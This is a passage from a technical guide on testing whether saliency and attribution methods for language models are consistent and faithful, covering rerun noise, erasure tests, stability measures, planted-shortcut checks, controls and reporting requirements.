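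Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ran this kind of rerun check on medical data with 30 features instead of text. They computed KernelSHAP scores for one small neural network 20 times. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores by sampling and replaces missing features with values from a set of background examples. These examples changed on every run. They then compared the variation across these runs with the variation between 20 networks trained from different random starting points.

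| What varied | Feature pairs that often changed order | Average share of comparisons with a changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 background examples, redrawn | 47 of 435 (11%) | 0.03 |
| 200 background examples, redrawn | 18 of 435 (4%) | 0.02 |
| The trained network | 380 of 435 (87%) | 0.28 |

("Often" means in more than 10% of comparisons.)

The first two rows indicate that most of the instability in the third did not come from KernelSHAP. Using four times as many background examples cut the number of unstable pairs by more than half but took four times as much computation. A consistency test on text can use the same design, with edited inputs in place of retrained networks.

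### When the model varies instead of the input

The same paper also reports results for token attributions. Caraker and colleagues made ten variants of DistilBERT by adding random noise to its attention parameters. They ranked the words of ten sentences by the attention each word received, averaged over all heads and layers. The rankings from different variants had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.637, and "extremely" and "poor" changed order half the time. Unlike a consistency test, this experiment kept the sentences fixed, so 0.637 measures how much the attribution depends on the model's exact parameters.

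Even for that question, the figure is probably too pessimistic. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, about as large as the random weights that models like BERT start training with, so some of the variants may no longer have worked properly. When Caraker and colleagues instead fine-tuned DistilBERT for sentiment five times with different seeds, the mean correlation was 0.956 after one pass through the data and 0.965 after three. They present the attention results as preliminary evidence, outside the scope of their theorem.

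Ding and Koehn also compared each network's attributions with those of its smaller imitation on the same input. With SmoothGrad on the feminine Winobias cases, the average correlation was 0.656 for the transformer and 0.063 for the QRNN, both lower than the corresponding values for edited inputs.

In a consistency test, both inputs of a pair must therefore go through the same saved copy of the model, because a retrained copy would add its own variation. A score from one copy also may not hold for another, even with the same architecture and training data. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about RoBERTa-large in general should repeat the test on several trained copies and report the spread of scores.

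### Large generative models

All the models in the three benchmarks have well under a billion parameters. Ding and Koehn found that results from smaller models don't simply carry over to larger ones, so none of the rankings above can be assumed to hold for current generative models.

Many of those models are available only through an interface that returns text, so methods that need attention weights or gradients can't be used on them. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea behind LIME to this situation. The method makes small edits to a prompt, uses a text distance to measure how much the output changes, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the token scores. They tested it on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, all now old, and concluded that the attributions were reliable.

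Dehghani and colleagues list consistency and stability as separate metrics. These words mean different things in different papers, so before comparing a "consistency" score with the ones above, it helps to check whether it comes from edited inputs or from repeated runs on the same input.

Noise in a method like gSMILE can come from the random choice of prompt edits and, if the model samples its words at random, from the model's output. To separate the two, the evaluator can first generate new outputs from the same edited prompts, then repeat the whole procedure with new edits as well. If the scores already vary widely with the same edits, the solution is to generate several outputs per prompt. If they vary widely only with new edits, the method needs more edited prompts.

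If each attribution uses 500 edited prompts, five runs on both inputs in each of 100 pairs take half a million model calls. A random sample of perhaps 20 pairs can give an estimate of the noise with fewer calls, provided that it includes long and short inputs and every kind of edit in the test.

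## Deciding what a high or low score shows

With the steps so far, an evaluator can work out how far a MAP of 0.79 lies above chance and how much of the shortfall is noise. The score still doesn't show whether the attribution is faithful, because unfaithful attributions sometimes score high and faithful ones sometimes score low. Papers often treat consistent attributions as faithful anyway. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), for example, presents higher consistency under controlled edits as a sign of greater faithfulness.

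### Unfaithful attributions with high scores

A method that always ranks the last word first ignores the model, and so does one that looks up each word in a fixed list of scores. The table gives their MAP for three edits to "the film is a dull mess", assuming the list scores "film" and "movie" alike and ranks "honestly" last.

| Edited version | Position only | Fixed word list |
|---|---|---|
| "the movie is a dull mess" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
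| "honestly the film is a dull mess" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "a dull mess is the film" | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The syntax change exposes the position-only method, which gets the lowest MAP possible for six words. Nothing in the table exposes the word list.

Real saliency methods show milder forms of both biases. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and the models performed at about chance level. Unbiased attributions would have given each of the 20 positions the top score equally often. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient on ModernBERT strongly favoured the start of the input, while integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. The pattern depended on the model and its random seed as well as the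 method. These biases probably matter less in a model trained on real text, which has real signals to rely on, but they would still raise the agreement between two versions of a sentence.

A developer can also raise consistency on purpose by averaging an attribution over nearby inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a result that such smoothing makes an attribution less sensitive to small changes in the input and, under certain conditions, doesn't make it less accurate. Accuracy here means low infidelity:

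infidelity = average of (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

where φ is the list of attribution scores, I is a random change to the input and f is the model's output. The formula compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs. Stability and accuracy therefore don't have to conflict, but stability alone is cheap. An attribution that never changes is perfectly stable and can have very high infidelity.

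### Faithful attributions with low scores

As with the classifier that relied on "film", a faithful attribution must sometimes change when the input is edited. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that consistency tests then count a change in how the model reached its prediction as a fault in the attribution. Checking that the label stays the same is only a weak safeguard, because in a two-class task even a model that picked labels at random would keep its label half the time.

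To show that the problem is real, they trained a model whose evidence is visible without any saliency method. An extractor picks 20% of the words, and a classifier sees only those words. They searched for synonym swaps that changed the extractor's choice as much as possible without changing the predicted sentiment. With 10% of the words swapped, 31.8% of the short film reviews in their test had an edited version in which the extractor chose none of its original words, even counting synonyms as the same word. With 20% swapped, the figure was 50.5%. For those reviews, a faithful attribution would have had to highlight completely different words before and after the swaps.

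These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so ordinary edits would presumably lower the score less. The extractor may also be more erratic than an ordinary classifier, because when several words in a review would each justify the label, a tiny change can decide which one the extractor picks. Still, the experiment shows that a low score doesn't prove the saliency method is at fault.

Ju and colleagues suggest testing on models trained to resist such edits and excluding low-confidence predictions. The first remedy changes the model, so the result may not apply to the one people use. The second is easy to adopt, provided that the evaluator reports how many pairs it removes.

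Another, better reply to the objection is to compare saliency methods on the same pairs. The edits to the English film reviews affected RoBERTa-large in the same way whichever method was used, yet attention had a much higher MAP than integrated gradients. If the model's reasoning mostly held steady, integrated gradients showed changes that didn't happen, whereas attention missed real changes if the reasoning mostly changed. Unless the two methods measure different things, at least one of them is wrong, though the MAP scores can't show which.

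### What erasure tests say about the same attributions

Wang and colleagues also ran two erasure tests, which might be expected to settle the matter. Both come from ERASER, and both start from the rationale r, the top-scored words of the input x:

sufficiency = F(x) − F(r)

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without r)

F is the probability the model gives to the class in question. Low sufficiency is good because it means the rationale alone nearly preserves the prediction, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means removing the rationale lowers F substantially. Suppose a classifier gives "the film is a dull mess" a 0.95 probability of being negative, "dull mess" 0.90 and "the film is a" 0.55. The rationale "dull mess" then has a sufficiency of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0.40.

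For RoBERTa-large on English sentiment, the erasure tests put the three methods in a very different order from MAP:

| Saliency method | MAP | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 75.9 | 0.301 | 0.095 |
| LIME | 62.9 | 0.053 | 0.505 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 0.130 | 0.260 |

Attention is the most consistent method but does worst on both erasure tests. Deleting the fifth of the words it ranks highest lowers the probability by less than a tenth, while keeping only those words lowers it by three tenths.

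Wang and colleagues think the erasure scores are not calculated accurately and consistently enough for attention. Their evidence is that, on the LSTM, the three methods overlap about equally with human rationales (36.6 to 36.9), but attention has much worse sufficiency (0.123, against −0.025 for integrated gradients and −0.040 for LIME). This isn't convincing, because two sets of words can overlap equally with the human ones and still contain different words, and overlap with human rationales measures only plausibility. The calculation is also the same for every method, since it uses only the chosen words.

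The simpler explanation is that attention consistently picks words that can be removed with little effect on this model's predictions. The pattern across models is consistent with this. From the LSTM to RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large, attention's MAP on sentiment rises, while its comprehensiveness falls from 0.298 to 0.128 to 0.095. Comparing comprehensiveness across models is rough, because it depends on how confident each model is. The ERASER results also support this explanation. On a fact-checking dataset, DeYoung and colleagues reported a comprehensiveness of 0.037 for attention, 0.212 for LIME and 0.034 for the random scores they included as a reference.

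The conflict is less severe on textual similarity, where attention on RoBERTa-large has better sufficiency than integrated gradients (0.136 against 0.224) and almost the same comprehensiveness. Attention is therefore not always both stable and uninformative.

#### Are the erasure tests fair to LIME?

LIME's lead should be discounted somewhat, because LIME calculates its scores by removing words and observing the output, which is nearly what an erasure test does. Ju and colleagues showed how much such a resemblance can matter. They took three attribution methods: leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE replaces the other words with padding. They then measured how far BERT's confidence fell when they altered the input in each of these ways.

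| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

A higher score is better, and each method outscores the others on the test that most resembles it. LIME works by deleting words, so part of its advantage in Wang and colleagues' results could come from its resemblance to the test. But integrated gradients doesn't delete words, and it also beats attention on both measures for sentiment, so the resemblance can't explain why attention comes last.

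Later work found the same dependence in larger models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models by keeping the top 20% of words and either deleting the rest or replacing them with words from other texts. They counted how often the chosen words preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. For Llama 3.2 with attention on an inference task, the chosen words did better than the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. In 18 of 56 English configurations with deletion, the chosen words did better less than half the time. Three of those 18 were above 48%, which may be no different from chance, and the other 15 would have gone unnoticed without the random sets for comparison.

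#### Tasks where erasure is awkward

Wang and colleagues preferred consistency tests for tasks other than classification. In reading comprehension, for example, a consistency test leaves the answer in place, while deleting the rationale can remove it. If the rationale contains the answer "north" and the evaluator deletes the rationale, the model can no longer choose "north", whether or not the other words in the rationale mattered.

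This advantage is smaller than it was in 2022, because a generative model can assign a probability to any fixed response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses such probabilities to compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for six models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of a prompt, starting with the highest-scored, and measures how quickly the probability of the output falls.

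The damaged text remains a problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that unnatural inputs can cause unrelated behaviour in a large model, such as a refusal. They also point out that a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text. This affects consistency tests too. If the model learned in training where the Normans settled, its answer will stay the same after an edit to the passage, however differently it processes the new version.

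### Sensitivity and stability

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) introduced two new measures meant to avoid the weaknesses of both kinds of test.

**Sensitivity** adds noise to the embeddings of the top-scored words while leaving every word in place. An attack algorithm searches for the smallest noise that changes the prediction. If those words matter, a little noise should be enough, so a lower value is better.

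**Stability** is a consistency test with an automatic search. The program swaps words for synonyms, starting with the most important words, and looks for the version whose attribution has the lowest Spearman correlation with the original attribution. It may change only a limited number of words, and the model's score for its prediction must stay within a fixed distance of the original score. The score limit is stricter than requiring the same label, so it answers part of the objection from Ju and colleagues. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability could still come from the model.

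These are some of their results for BERT on short film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sensitivity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |
| Plain gradient (L2 norm) | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.208 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.853 |

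LIME again does best on the erasure tests and badly on stability. On longer reviews its stability was only 0.002.

Random scores have an average Spearman correlation of −0.343 in the last column. Unrelated rankings would normally average 0, but the search keeps the worst of many versions. The same selection must lower the scores of any method with sampling noise, because the search tends to find the version where the noise was worst. LIME's low stability score therefore probably exaggerates how much its attributions would change under an ordinary synonym swap.

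VaPGD, which Yin and colleagues proposed, moves the word embeddings in several small steps that lower the model's score, then measures how far each one has moved. It scores best on sensitivity, but the sensitivity test uses the same kind of attack, so here too the result may partly reflect the similarity between the test and the method. The plain gradient does almost as well on both new measures.

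### Checking against planted shortcuts

These tests disagree partly because nobody knows which words the model used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by deciding in advance which words the model would use.

One group of researchers copied some examples from a real dataset, inserted made-up tokens at random positions and set the label according to those tokens. In the simplest version, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In a harder version, both tokens appear and their order decides the label. The researchers added the new examples to the original training data, which made it 20% larger, and trained a model on the mixture.

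They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. On a test set where every example contained the shortcut, models trained on the mixture were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time. The planted tokens alone therefore predict the label, and a faithful attribution should rank them at the top. A method that used only token position would find a single planted token in a 20-word review about one time in 20.

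Yin et al. and Bastings et al. both tested BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on the same collection of short film reviews, so their results can be compared to check whether the more stable methods are also better at finding a known answer. The last column gives the share of the two planted tokens that appear in the top two, for the version where their order matters.

| Model | Saliency method | Comprehensiveness | Stability | Planted tokens found |
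|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.371 | 0.850 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.729 | 0.71 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.562 | 0.458 | 0.77 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.336 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.196 | 0.860 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.606 | 0.767 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.609 | 0.563 | 0.85 |

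(Integrated gradients and LIME have several settings. The last column uses a mask or unknown-word baseline for the first and 3,000 altered copies for the second.)

On BERT, the most stable method finds every planted token and the least stable finds the fewest, but on the LSTM the most stable method finds the fewest. Comprehensiveness correctly ranks the gradient's L2 norm last on the LSTM, but ranks it only third on BERT, where it was the best. Neither measure reliably predicts which method will find the planted tokens. The comparison is loose, since the two papers trained separate models and the stability figures come from a worst-case search, but it is a good reason not to choose a method on stability alone.

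Small changes in settings also matter a lot here. When Bastings and colleagues reduced the gradient to one score per token by taking its mean instead of its norm, the share on BERT fell from 1.00 to 0.42.

An evaluator can combine the two kinds of test by taking inputs with a planted shortcut, editing only the other words, and confirming that the model still gets nearly all the edited inputs right. The reason for the prediction is then known to be the same before and after the edit, so if the planted tokens drop in the ranking, the saliency method is at fault. If the evaluator instead replaces "#0" with "#1", the prediction should flip and the new token should rank first.

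A planted token is much more conspicuous than most real cues, so a method that finds it may still miss them. Planting a token also tests only whether a method can detect something that is present. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used pairs of texts that differed by a known sentiment signal, and scored a model's internal features instead of its input tokens. Attribution located inserted signals fairly well (0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but located deleted ones barely better than chance (0.520).

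### Controls to run

Three inexpensive controls cover most of the objections above.

The evaluator can replace the saliency method with random scores, drawn separately for the two versions of each input, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Averaged over many draws, the result should match the chance level for the measure. If it is clearly higher, part of the procedure is adding agreement, such as a tie rule that follows the order of the text or a filter that drops weak correlations.

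Scores based only on word position go through the same procedure, once with the first word ranked highest and once with the last. If the real method has a MAP of 0.85 on synonym swaps and position alone has 1.00, the 0.85 is no evidence that the method responds to the model. Syntax changes are more informative here because they move the words. A fixed word list, for example one that scores rare words above common ones, is a useful second baseline because its scores don't change when words move. An evaluator with access to the model can also run the saliency method on a copy with random weights, since any agreement that remains can't come from anything the model learned.

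The last control is to split the results into three groups: pairs where the predicted probability barely moved, pairs where it moved but the label held, and pairs where the label flipped. Splitting by label alone would miss a fall in probability from 0.97 to 0.55, which leaves the label unchanged. The evaluator should fix the boundary between the first two groups before looking at any attributions.

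Only pairs whose prediction stays the same are a fair test of stability. If a method's attributions agree as well across flipped predictions as across unchanged ones, the method probably isn't following the model closely. But an input near the boundary between two classes can flip after a very small change in the model's reasoning, so high agreement may be accurate in that case.

### What to report

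Several of the published scores discussed above are hard to interpret because the papers omit a detail that would take one line. To let someone else reproduce a consistency score, a report must state:

- the exact model, how many trained copies the evaluator tested, and which output the attributions explain
- the saliency method with all its settings, such as the baseline and number of steps, the number of altered copies, the random seeds, or the attention layer and heads
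- how the scores for embedding dimensions and word pieces became one score per word, and whether the scores are signed
- who or what made the edits, how many pairs there are of each kind, and whether anyone checked that the same rationale should still apply
- how the words were matched, and the treatment of unmatched words, repeated words and special tokens
- the formula of the measure, with the length of the lists and any parameter such as k or p
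- the rule for ties and near-ties
- every reason for excluding a pair, including undefined values and significance filters, with the number of pairs it removed
- the average and spread for each kind of edit and each prediction group, and how the evaluator averaged several versions of one original
- the results of the controls and of rerunning the method on unedited inputs

Publishing the raw token scores and the word matches for every pair is even better, because anyone can then compute a different measure or apply a different tie rule without access to the model.
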